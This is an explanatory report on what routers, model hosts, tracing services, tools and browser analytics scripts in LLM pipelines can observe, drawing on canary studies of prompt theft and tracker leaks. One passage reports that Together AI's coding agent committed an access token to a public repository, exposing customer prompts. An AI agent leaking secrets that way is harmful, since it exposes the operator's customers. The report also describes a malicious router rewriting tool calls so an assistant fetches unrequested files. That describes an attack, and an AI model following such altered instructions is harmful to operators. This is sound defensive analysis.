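# What third-party components in an LLM pipeline can learn from the data that passes through them

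## What each vendor in an LLM pipeline can see

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to the text it receives. Organisations use LLMs to build assistants that answer customers, search contracts or write code, but few run every part of an assistant themselves. One company might host the model, while another stores the documents and a third records errors. The organisation that runs the application and chooses these vendors is called the operator, and the chain of services that a request passes through is called the pipeline. Most vendors in the pipeline see only some of the data that passes through it.

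Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and vendors usually bill by the token. The prompt is everything the model receives for one reply. It normally opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator writes and the user seldom sees. The user's question comes later. A model has no built-in access to an operator's private files, so many applications add retrieval, in which software searches the files for relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt as retrieved context. The search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts on similar subjects have similar numbers. A vector database stores these lists and finds the ones nearest to the query's. A tool call is a short structured message the model produces to have the application do something, such as look up a date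 in a calendar. Most services use streaming, sending the reply in small pieces while the model is still producing it.

### One question on its way through the pipeline

A lawyer at a firm that advises on company sales types a question into the firm's AI assistant: "Does clause 14 let Northgate withdraw from the Halden purchase before 30 June?" The firm is the operator, which runs the application on its own server and buys the other components of the pipeline.

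The application first sends the question to a safety filter, which checks it for prohibited content, and to an embedding service, which turns it into a list of numbers. The application sends those numbers to the vector database, which returns the passages with the nearest embeddings: clause 14, the definition of the completion date and perhaps a partner's memo on Northgate's financing. The application then assembles the prompt from the system prompt, these passages, the question and a list of available tools, and sends it to a router. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the router authenticates the caller, picks an account with one of several model hosts from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the streamed reply and records the token usage.

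In this case the model first returns a tool call for calendar entries up to 30 June that mention Halden. The application runs the search on an outside calendar service, adds the entries to the prompt and sends the full prompt through the router again, since the model retains nothing from the first call. The model then returns an answer, which the safety filter checks before the lawyer reads it. Throughout, the application also sends a tracing service a step-by-step record of the request, called a trace, which the firm's engineers use for debugging.

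The table shows what each party receives in a typical set-up. The operator's own settings can change several of the entries.

| Observer | Text it receives | Other data it receives | Outside its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding service | The question; earlier, every document the firm indexed | Text length, time, the firm's account | System prompt, calendar entries, answer |
| Vector database | Stored passages, if the firm keeps their text there | The question's embedding, which passages matched, time | The wording of the question, the answer |
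| Safety filter | The question and the answer | Its own verdict, time, account | Contract passages and calendar entries, unless the firm sends the full prompt |
| Router | System prompt, question, passages, tool calls, calendar entries, answer | Token counts, timing, chosen model, the firm's account | Documents that retrieval did not select |
| Model host | The same text as the router | Token counts, timing, the router's account | Documents that retrieval did not select; often the firm's account |
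| Tracing service | A copy of whatever steps the firm records, often all of them | Durations, errors, costs, user and session identifiers | Only what the firm leaves out |
| Calendar tool | "Halden", a date range, the matching entries | The lawyer's calendar account, time | The question, the contract, the answer |
| Network carrier | None | Addresses at both ends, usually the server's name, packet sizes and timing | All text |

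*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) counts attached documents, images and code as part of a user's query. Here, the contract passages and the partner's memo reveal far more than the lawyer's 78-character question. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a design for masking sensitive text before it goes to a model, lists retrieval queries, memory writes, tool arguments and logs among the places where raw user content may reach downstream observers. Even small fragments of that content can do harm. The calendar service never receives the contract, but "Halden" next to a date in June is enough for its staff to learn that something is due and roughly when.

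One company can also provide several components. OpenAI sells model access, embeddings, moderation (a safety filter) and vector storage, and a firm that bought all four would let OpenAI see the data sent to each. Retention varies by service. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days on its main text and embedding services. It keeps none for moderation, and it holds vector stores until the customer deletes them. If the model calls a remote tool server, the tool company's retention policy covers the data sent there.

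### Why encryption on the wire does not keep vendors out

Nearly every connection in the example uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing. *RFC 9846* (Rescorla), the current standard for TLS 1.3, specifies that data sent over an established connection is visible only to the endpoints, even if an attacker completely controls the network between them.

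TLS protects data between the endpoints of a connection, and the router is an endpoint. The law firm's application connects to the router, where the encryption ends, and the router opens a second connection to the model host. The router therefore holds the whole exchange as plain text: prompts, tool definitions and results, any credentials in the traffic, and the reply. Xie and colleagues cite a measurement study that found routers abusing this position. TLS still works as designed in those cases, because it delivers the data intact to the router. The embedding service and the tracing service are also endpoints, as is the model host, which in ordinary deployments has to decrypt a prompt before a model can process it.

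An endpoint may belong to a company the operator never picked. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare for requests to its US and European regional addresses, so that decryption takes place inside the chosen region. Cloudflare is a sub-processor (a vendor's vendor), and it deserves a row in the table even though the law firm has no dealings with it. Not all intermediaries decrypt, however. *RFC 9849* distinguishes a provider that terminates the TLS connection itself from one that relays it to a server further back. The relaying provider can read only the unencrypted parts of the opening handshake. An operator therefore needs to find out whether each company in the middle of a pipeline terminates the connection or relays it.

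TLS hides the text from the network carrier, but the carrier can still see the addresses, the size and timing of the packets and, usually, the name of the server, which the first message of a TLS connection carries unencrypted. Encrypted Client Hello, specified by Rescorla and colleagues, hides the name in that message, although unencrypted name lookups and the server's address can still reveal it. The carrier can still see packet sizes and timing. TLS lets applications choose whether to pad their messages to disguise their length, and Rescorla warns that strong defences against analysis of packet sizes and timing will probably slow the connection and add traffic.

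### Views and leakage functions

Cryptographers define exactly what a party in a protocol sees, which they call its view. *How To Simulate It* (Pan, 2021) restates Yehuda Lindell's definition of the view as (*w*, *r*; *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ), where *w* is the party's own input, *r* is the random numbers it drew, and each *m* is a message it received. A vendor in a pipeline also knows when each message arrived, how large it was, and whose account paid for it. For a pipeline, therefore, an observer's view has to mean everything it receives: text, numbers, sizes, times and identifiers.

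The leakage function, written *L*, is a formal statement of what an observer learns from a request even when a protection works as designed. The concept is standard in searchable encryption, in which a client keeps encrypted documents on a server and searches them without letting the server read them. *Forward Private Searchable Symmetric Encryption with Optimized I/O Efficiency* (2017) explains that the field needed it because all existing schemes leaked something to the server in exchange for efficiency. A proof could therefore show only that a scheme leaked no more than its designers allowed. A typical item of leakage in *Dynamic Local Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (2022) is the query pattern, meaning which earlier searches or updates concerned the same keyword. The server can tell that a search repeats an earlier one without learning the keyword.

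A proof that nothing else leaks compares two hypothetical worlds. In the real world, an adversary watches the system handle a request *x*. In the ideal world, a program called the simulator receives only *L*(*x*) and must fabricate a view, meaning what the adversary would see. If no efficient adversary can tell the fabricated view from the real one, except with negligible probability, then the real view contains nothing useful beyond *L*(*x*), because the simulator produced its view from *L*(*x*) alone. *STAR* (2021), a protocol for aggregating users' reports, uses this method to show that an attacker learns the protocol's output plus a bounded, specified leakage.

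Xie and colleagues use a second formulation, which is easier to apply to a live pipeline. The adversary picks two requests with the same leakage, *L*(*x*₀) = *L*(*x*₁). A hidden coin flip β decides which one the system processes, and the adversary guesses β′. The system keeps requests confidential if |Pr[β′ = β] − ½| is negligible, meaning the adversary does almost no better than chance. Xie and colleagues apply this test to a router sealed inside isolated hardware, whose permitted leakage still includes lengths and timing.

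If the carrier's leakage function gave only the length of the lawyer's question, the question about Northgate would be indistinguishable from the same question about a company called Southgate, since both have 78 characters. In the actual pipeline, however, the Southgate question also pulls different passages into the prompt, changes the length of the answer, and shifts the timing of the pause for the calendar. Each of these is a further component of *L*, and the definition guarantees that the two requests are indistinguishable only if they match on all of them. An ordinary router is the extreme case, since its leakage function is *L*(*x*) = *x*, so only identical requests have identical leakage and the definition provides no protection.

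Even a correct leakage function doesn't show how much an observer can infer from the leaked data. An observer who sees a question's length learns little if ten thousand plausible questions have the same length. Rescorla notes that traffic analysis is particularly easy when there are few possible messages to tell apart, as with a video server that has a fixed catalogue. Much the same applies to an assistant that mostly gets a dozen standard questions.

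Observers can also learn more by pooling their data. *Spruce* (2026), a scheme for searching embeddings on outside servers, splits each lookup between two servers, and its security theorem covers the case where one is corrupted. If the two collude, the stored content stays confidential because neither holds the encryption key, but they could combine their halves of a lookup to work out which entry the client wanted. The Northgate pipeline has less protection against collusion. Its embedding service has the question and its vector database has the passages that matched it, so together they could reconstruct most of the prompt.

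### Ways of losing data and kinds of observer

Information can leak through a vendor in three ways. Someone may extract it deliberately, for example by scanning passing prompts for passwords. An outsider may breach the vendor and take the data it holds. Or the vendor may infer something the operator never sent from data the operator sent on purpose. If four lawyers at one firm search their calendars for "Halden" in the last week of June, the calendar service can guess that the Halden deal is in trouble. Deleting names does not rule out such inferences. *BodhiPromptShield* includes in its threat model an adversary who infers private attributes from the context that remains after direct identifiers are removed.

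A vendor may be honest but curious, malicious, or compromised. An honest-but-curious vendor performs its service correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it sees. *Whistledown* (2025), a tool that transforms prompts to protect the people they mention, assumes that the model provider is of this kind, answering as expected but possibly analysing and retaining every prompt. The concern is that many prompts add up to a profile that someone can use for advertising or sell to a data broker. A malicious vendor departs from the service it promised, for example by lying about its settings or tampering with the data that passes through it. In one attack that Xie and colleagues consider, a router rewrites tool calls only when a chosen keyword appears, so an auditor who sends a limited number of test requests finds nothing wrong. A compromised vendor means no harm, but an intruder controls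 some of its systems. The intruder can see what the vendor sees and, if the vendor keeps records, what it saw in the past.

These categories do not correspond one to one. An intruder can also draw inferences from stolen text, and an honest-but-curious vendor's archive is what makes a later breach serious. For an operator, the more useful distinction is probably whether the observer can act. A curious vendor sees only what it is sent, so it cannot read a document that never enters the prompt, although it may still guess at the contents. A malicious router can see more by altering a tool call so that the assistant fetches files nobody asked for. Ganesh and colleagues therefore hold that protecting against honest-but-curious providers requires different mechanisms from protecting against malicious attackers.

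### A vendor that reads everything and stores nothing

Some vendors offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. If the model host in the Northgate example fully keeps this promise, it holds the prompt in memory while the model runs, returns the response, and then retains neither.

By the definition above, a view consists of what an observer receives, so this host still sees everything. Its leakage function is *L*(*x*) = *x*, the same as for a host that archives prompts for ten years. The promise not to store prompts limits how long that view lasts. An intruder cannot take prompts that were processed before the break-in, but can copy each new prompt as it passes through. The promise does little to limit what the host can infer, since the host can draw a conclusion from text in memory and keep the conclusion after discarding the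 text.

Vendors openly derive information from customers' text for safety reasons, even under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Under its ZDR agreements, Anthropic does not store inputs or outputs, except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse, but it retains the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that evaluate each interaction under ZDR, and previews another that looks for patterns across related interactions. When the new system identifies a risk, OpenAI receives a signal about the type of activity, but its staff cannot access the text. The Northgate question would presumably trigger no signal, but if a company tests malware all day, the steady run of cybersecurity alerts would give OpenAI a fairly good idea of its business.

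Vendors can still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines the company's older ZDR arrangement as no storage "at rest" after the response is returned. If the customer uses prompt caching, Anthropic holds key-value representations in memory until the cache expires. These are intermediate numbers that the model computes from a prompt and can reuse when a later prompt begins the same way. OpenAI may keep encrypted key-value data on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for up to two years, and it normally requires 30 days' retention for its strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible customers can avoid that requirement through a newer arrangement that keeps the safety data in their own storage.

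Prompts can also remain in memory after a model has finished processing them. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a canary, here a unique random identifier, into each prompt they sent to models on their own machines, then searched the serving program's memory after the model had finished. They recovered prompts because ordinary processing had left several plaintext copies behind, and a wiping routine removed only some of them. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, they also found a flaw that let one authenticated client restore another's saved conversation, which worked in all 200 trials. They tested consumer software, and a commercial host may well clean up better, but a customer who has only a ZDR clause cannot check whether the host erased the text.

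## Routers, gateways and model hosts that read the full text

Operators use routers because a router gives the application one address, one bill and one request format, and lets engineers change models by editing a line of settings. The router receives every request in plain text. OpenRouter offers more than 600 models from more than 80 hosts, as Rašić notes in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (2026), and Miller, in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), puts its traffic at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

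### From one encrypted connection to the next

Before the law firm's assistant sends the Northgate prompt, the application opens a TLS connection to the router, whose address the firm's engineers entered in the settings. The application confirms that the certificate bears the router's name, and the two machines set up encryption keys that nobody else holds. The application shows no warning because it was configured to connect to the router.

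The application then sends a header and a body through the connection. The header contains the key that identifies the firm's account with the router. The body names a model and contains the system prompt, the conversation so far, the contract passages and the tool definitions. The router decrypts everything, checks the account key and reads the model's name to decide where to send the request. It may also rearrange the body, since model hosts use slightly different formats. It then replaces the firm's key, which wouldn't work with the host, with its own. Finally, it encrypts the request again with different encryption keys and sends it over a second TLS connection. The reply comes back through the router, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the application.

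The router has to read the model's name and replace the account key. Both are encrypted, so it must decrypt the request first. An operator should therefore assume that the router provider's staff and software can read everything, unless the operator has specifically bought a router that runs inside isolated hardware.

The text also often includes credentials. A coding assistant might open a configuration file to find out why a program cannot reach its database, which puts the database password in the prompt as part of a tool result. Some model hosts also let the application put an access token for an outside tool server directly in the request. The application normally resends the whole conversation with each call, so a password read after the third of forty requests reaches the router 37 times. Someone who sees only the last request still gets nearly the whole conversation.

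At the model host, a request usually passes through a front-end server that decrypts it, checks the account and enforces limits before sending it to the machine that runs the model. An intruder on the front-end server can therefore read prompts without access to that machine.

### Resale chains

The law firm chose its router and can read the router's privacy policy, but it often can't choose which companies handle the request after that. The router picks a host from its pool by price, speed or some other rule. That host may run the model itself or pass the request to another company, which may also pass it on. Each company in the chain decrypts the request, replaces the credential with its own and encrypts it again for the next company. The later companies generally don't learn the firm's name from the account data, since each sees only the account of the company before it. But they do receive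 the full text, and the contents of a partner's memo on the Halden purchase would probably identify the firm even without a letterhead.

A chain can start with a product that doesn't look like a router. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the model host Fireworks AI disclosed a breach that exposed some chats with Notion AI, the assistant built into a note-taking product. Many of the people who wrote those chats had probably never heard of Fireworks.

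A gateway may not know which company hosts the model that handles a request. Tangle, a gateway through which independent sellers offer access to models, explains in its documentation on *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* that the sellers report which host they use and that Tangle cannot verify this. It therefore excludes them from requests that require ZDR. This implies that a request without the ZDR setting may go to a host that Tangle cannot identify.

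A router can also spread one conversation across several hosts. If it picks one of five hosts at random for each request, and a conversation takes twenty requests, the chance that a given host receives none of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Each request repeats the earlier text, so all five hosts will probably receive a large part of the conversation. Some routers reduce this spread by keeping a conversation with one host so that it can reuse cached work. An operator can also name the permitted hosts, and Rašić advises OpenRouter's customers to do so. This controls where the router sends a request, but it doesn't stop the host from forwarding the request to another company.

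### Planted credentials in cheap and free routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether routers abuse their position. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They exposed the routers to canaries, including credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts they owned. Seventeen routers touched the AWS credentials, and one router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed.

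The figure of 17 out of 428 routers, about 4%, does not measure how many read their customers' traffic, because the canaries would not detect an owner who read every prompt but left the credentials alone. The count can also wrongly include a router that forwards to another router, if the theft happened further along the chain.

Liu and colleagues tested that second possibility by deliberately leaking one of their own OpenAI keys and setting up poorly secured decoy services, then watching what traffic arrived. The leaked key was used for 100 million tokens. The decoys handled two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions the agent was running autonomously, so nobody was approving each step and probably nobody noticed which secrets went into the prompts. A router that steals nothing can still expose its customers'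 data if it saves money by sending their requests through keys or services of unknown origin.

The sample is weak evidence of how often enterprise gateways misbehave. A free router has to recover the cost of its tokens, and an anonymous marketplace seller has little reputation to lose, whereas a company that sells gateways to banks has contracts, auditors and named directors. But an enterprise gateway holds the same plain text, and the customer cannot see what the gateway does with it. If an auditor tested 30 randomly chosen enterprise gateways and saw no canary used, the result would rule out only theft rates above roughly 10%, at 95% confidence. The test would also miss thieves who don't try the credentials they find.

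### Two million prompts to mainstream services

In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a test of services that ordinary companies use. HD Moore, its chief research officer, describes the work in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Between July and November his team sent about two million prompts containing canaries. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the canaries were AWS keys, passwords, host names and web links that existed nowhere else. The AWS keys worked, but they belonged to empty accounts.

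The test works only if each secret appears in one place. If Dragos sends a key in a single request to a single host and somebody later tries to log in with it, somebody has read that request or a copy of it. The time of the login gives the latest possible date for the theft, and the login's origin may help identify the thief. The login does not by itself show which company on the route lost the key.

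Intruders were taking data from at least three model hosts, and none knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, an intruder stole every request Dragos sent to one host during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of the keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the intruder was copying traffic where it first reached the host.

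The thief tried some keys within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS, looking for stored files and more secrets. Secrets from two of the hosts were used on the same rented server, so one attacker appears to have broken into both. The hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the intruders copied those requests too.

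Other prompts leaked without a break-in, through a marketplace for model access that sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers set low prices, switched on request logging and read the requests they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. The same machine tested several of the planted AWS keys.

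Dragos had sent one of those keys only through a different router, which was forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. That router's provider has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. When Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems it could not identify, so undisclosed hops are probably not rare. The hidden forwarding may be the study's most worrying result for operators, because a customer who deliberately avoided the marketplace could still have had prompts read by a stranger there.

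Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". Prompts sent to US hosts that resell the lab's models triggered the same fetching. The findings also include large American companies, one of which was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

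Fetched links are weaker evidence than stolen passwords, since an automated scanner can pick a link out of a prompt without anyone reading the rest. In one incident that is harder to dismiss, somebody posted a prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, six devices in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, and it concludes that the person who posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. A stored list of links would explain the posting equally well. Either way, some of the prompt's content had been stored for more than three weeks and had reached people the sender knew nothing about.

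These findings are a minimum, like Liu and colleagues' 4%. Canaries catch people who want credentials but would probably miss someone who wanted the Halden memo, since reading it doesn't require logging in anywhere.

### The replies from OpenRouter and the hosts

OpenRouter responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had removed three model hosts from its platform, notified all potentially affected customers, and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one host's entry point for one model, so a single host can have many. Some of the withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not the number of confirmed violations. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing and is checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. It will require assurances and validation before it restores any endpoint's eligibility. The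 findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

OpenRouter has not named the three hosts it removed, and Dragos has not named the three that intruders breached. Cornelißen points out that neither company has said whether these are the same three hosts. Miller repeats a list of the removed hosts from a social media post, but OpenRouter has not confirmed the list.

Several hosts have published their own accounts, and the causes differ considerably. At Together AI, an AI coding agent committed an access token to a public code repository. The token gave access to a private store of prompt samples that Together had collected for software testing, and an outsider downloaded them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the samples came from requests to three models, mostly on four days in June and July, and included five of the researchers'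 decoy credentials. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

An intruder on a Phala server could read prompts while they were being processed. The server was handling customers' requests without the company's full security hardening. According to Cornelißen, the incident affected requests to one DeepSeek model that arrived through OpenRouter from 21 October to 8 November.

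The host Novita reported a routing fault that sent some customers' requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax, the Chinese company that develops them. Novita said third parties might have read or stored the contents. Companies often choose an independent host for an open model to keep their prompts from its developer, and for those customers the fault would have defeated that purpose.

According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax replied on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. Some of the affected requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax has deleted the stored links and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached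 third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

This is a plausible explanation for automated fetching and doesn't imply any intent to spy, but the fetching would still break the promise. Many private documents are protected only by a link that outsiders cannot guess, so a log of links can give whoever reads it access to those documents. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious. It advised anyone who had used three of those models on its platform to treat every secret in their prompts as exposed and to revoke whatever had leaked.

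### LiteLLM and the gateway that an operator runs itself

An operator can run a gateway on its own servers instead of using an outside router, so no router company sees the traffic. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, translates between the formats of different model hosts and keeps the operator's account keys in one place. An operator that uses it is still running code that other people wrote.

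On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the intrusion to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner in their build system. The malicious versions searched the machines they were installed on for cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets, and sent any they found to the attackers. PyPI removed both versions within hours, but systems that automatically installed the newest release in the meantime could have received one.

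LiteLLM's developers and the operators who installed the package were honest, but attackers took over a component that both trusted, and it ran with whatever access the gateway had. A gateway server typically stores the operator's keys for every model host it uses, so one bad installation could expose all of those accounts. This malware targeted credentials, but code in the same position could have copied prompts just as easily, because a gateway decrypts and forwards them as a commercial router does. Operators who had pinned an earlier version were unaffected, which is a good reason to update a gateway deliberately rather than automatically.

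### Why zero data retention cannot bind an intruder or a hidden reseller

When a customer turns on zero data retention (ZDR) at OpenRouter, the router sends requests only to endpoints that have a ZDR policy, according to OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*. The setting affects which endpoint the router chooses but has no technical effect on the server there. If a host's policy is inaccurate, or its monitoring team has forgotten about a log, the router can still send requests to that host.

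The ZDR promise has also become narrower. That documentation defined ZDR as a host not storing data "for any period of time". OpenRouter's newer definition rules out routine storage after processing, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would screen all requests in transit, including ZDR requests, for such material and might keep flagged content for human review and reporting.

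ZDR limits retention but not access, so its value after a break-in depends on how long the intruder has been inside. Suppose a host keeps prompts for *R* days and an intruder goes undetected for *D* days. If the intruder can reach both the live traffic and the archive, they can steal *R* + *D* days of prompts. ZDR, if the host fully honors it, reduces *R* to zero but doesn't change *D*. At Phala, where the intruder could read requests for about 18 days, a 30-day archive within the intruder's reach would have raised the exposure to about 48 days. ZDR is valuable in such a case, but if an intruder stays for four months, the same archive adds only about a quarter to the loss.

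The Together leak came almost entirely from retention. The outsider downloaded stored samples, and if Together had never stored them, the token would have given access to an empty repository. A breach at the host NEAR AI in November 2026 exposed both stored data and live requests. The intruder retrieved stored chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) adds that on 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. Deleting old chats would have protected the customers whose histories were stored, but not those whose requests could be watched during processing.

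In two of the three breaches Dragos found, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). The hosts may have broken their promise and kept those requests, or they may have deleted them on time but after the intruder had copied them, which leaves the customer no better off. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote, as Constantin reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026).

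The promise also doesn't bind an undisclosed reseller, but for a different reason. The operator has an agreement with the router, and the router has one with the host. If the host secretly forwards requests to a marketplace, the seller there has made no promise to the operator or the router, and may not know that the customer asked for ZDR. Cornelißen reports Dragos's summary that a privacy flag binds only the first hop. The operator might have a claim against the host for breach of contract, but only if it finds out about the forwarding.

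Rašić goes further, calling ZDR "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and arguing that the OpenRouter affair was not a security breach, since the system worked as designed and some hosts broke their promises. That argument applies to the sellers who logged prompts but not to the three hosts that intruders had entered. An operator can avoid a dishonest seller by switching hosts, but this won't prevent every break-in, because honest hosts can be breached too.

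The settings are easy to misread. At OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes hosts that train on customers' data but still permits hosts that store it. To exclude those hosts too, a customer must require ZDR or change the data collection setting, which allows storage by default. Dragos recommends checking that such settings change where requests go. It also advises customers with sensitive material to buy directly from the company that runs the model, an option it considers the least exposed of any outside service. Buying directly removes the router and the resellers from the chain, but not the model host.

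## Analytics scripts, tracing services and tools that receive copies or fragments

Routers and model hosts need the text of a request to do their jobs. Analytics and tracing companies also receive data from the pipeline, although the answer would be the same without them. If the law firm removed the analytics script from its assistant's web page and switched off its tracing service, the lawyer asking about Northgate would notice no difference. The calendar service contributes to the answer, but it needs only a search term and some dates, and it may receive more.

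The analytics script reads the page in the lawyer's browser. The application sends the tracing service a copy of each step. The calendar service receives a message that the model writes, so what the service learns depends partly on what the model includes.

### What a script in the browser can read

Companies put analytics and advertising scripts on their websites to count visitors, find confusing buttons and learn which advertisement brought a customer. A developer installs one by pasting a few lines of code into the page. Each visitor's browser then downloads the vendor's script and runs it with much the same access to the page as the website's own code. TLS doesn't protect the page's data from the script, because the browser is an endpoint of the encrypted connection and holds the data unencrypted.

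The script responds to events, such as a page opening or a click. It typically reads the page's title and address and sends them to the vendor along with a cookie, an identifier that lets the vendor recognise the same browser later. On a shoe shop's website, this reveals that somebody looked at running shoes. But chat platforms usually generate a title for each conversation from the user's question. If the law firm's assistant did this, the page title might be "Northgate withdrawal from Halden purchase", and the script would send it to the vendor.

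Session replay scripts copy the text on the page, sometimes including text in the input box, so that developers can watch a recording of the visit later. Other tools record the label of whatever the user clicks, which in a chat interface may be the title of an old conversation.

### Titles, prompts and email addresses on 42 chat platforms

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 25 general-purpose chat platforms and 17 that specialise in education, health or law. On the general-purpose platforms, they created an account, asked about the weather, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist in a named neighbourhood, and then switched between the two chats. They recorded every outgoing request and searched those sent to outside tracking companies for the full prompt or full title.

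Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine of those also sent the user's prompts word for word. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, so every script that sent the address also sent the prompt. Each You.com prompt appeared in an average of 92 requests to Google. The prompts leaked from health chatbots included a test message about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

A list of requests doesn't show which action triggered each one. Bekos and colleagues therefore repeated the test in VisibleV8, a modified version of the Chromium browser that logs the calls scripts make to the browser's functions. They tested five actions in separate sessions: submitting a prompt, opening an earlier chat, deleting a chat, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button. Most sessions began with a prompt, so they compared these with the prompt-only session to isolate the effect of the second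 action. The log also showed which script sent the data and how that script read it.

Of the nine general-purpose platforms analysed in this way, six sent conversation data when the user submitted a prompt, and all nine did so when the user opened an earlier chat. The difference arises because a platform takes a moment to generate a chat's title, and the script may report the page view before the title is ready. Opening the chat later triggers another report, which includes the title. A developer who checked only what happens after submitting a prompt would have missed the leak on three platforms.

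Of the 21 platforms that leaked titles, 19 also sent an outside company the user's email address, which, unlike a cookie, usually identifies a person and not just a browser. On 15 of them, a single company received both the title and the email address.

| How the email address and the conversation data reached outside companies | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Same company, same request | 3 |
| Same company, separate requests with a shared identifier | 5 |
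| Same company, no shared identifier | 7 |
| Different companies | 4 |
| Platform sent no email address | 2 |

In the seven cases without a shared identifier, the company could perhaps still match the two by the user's network address or browser characteristics, though Bekos and colleagues did not observe a match. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation title and the email address together to both Meta and ByteDance. Some platforms sent a hash of the email address, a code computed from it. A hash hides the address from a stranger, but the same address always produces the same hash, so an advertising company that already knows the address can compute its hash and compare the two.

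Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta received more than 70% of the tracker requests from the 25 general-purpose platforms, so a user who switches chatbots may still be tracked by the same companies. The specialist platforms made fewer requests overall but sent a larger share of them to trackers, about 40%, compared with 22% for the general-purpose platforms.

These results cover free accounts on public websites. The researchers tested from the eastern United States in May 2026, accepted all cookies and ran one session per configuration. They measured only what left the browser, so nobody can tell from their data whether a tracking company ever looked at a title. ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers involved, and TheLawGPT corrected its settings after the researchers reported the leak. A law firm's internal assistant would probably have no advertising scripts, but it could easily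 have a session replay or analytics tool, since developers of business software use those too.

The leaks look mostly accidental, and several platforms' privacy policies rule out sharing data for targeted advertising. Bekos and colleagues think the platforms installed standard tracking tools in the usual way, without considering that a chat page's title contains what the user asked about.

### Links that open the whole conversation

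In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a manuscript from September 2026, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, mostly at the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, studied fewer services but varied the cookie choices and account types. They tested the websites of nine leading services and the Android apps of eight. All nine services used at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the websites and three of the apps disclosed conversation data (addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots).

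Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that five of nine websites disclosed conversation addresses and three disclosed titles. Bekos and colleagues studied 42 platforms, including the same nine, and also found that three of the nine (ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok) leaked titles. Of the other 33 platforms, 18 leaked titles, so lesser-known platforms seem to leak them more often.

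A conversation's address can reveal more than its title. Chat services usually give each conversation its own address, which contains a long identifier. If only the owner can open the conversation, a tracker that receives the address can tell when the user returns to it but can't read it. If anyone with the link can open the conversation, the tracker can too. In that case, the tracker can fetch *x* even if the leakage function *L*(*x*) contains only the address.

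Grok's conversation links were public by default. Cornelißen reports that they still were on 10 September, nearly five months after the researchers had informed xAI, Grok's developer. Perplexity made the conversations of users without accounts public. When a Grok user shared a chat, outside companies also received the text of a prompt and a screenshot.

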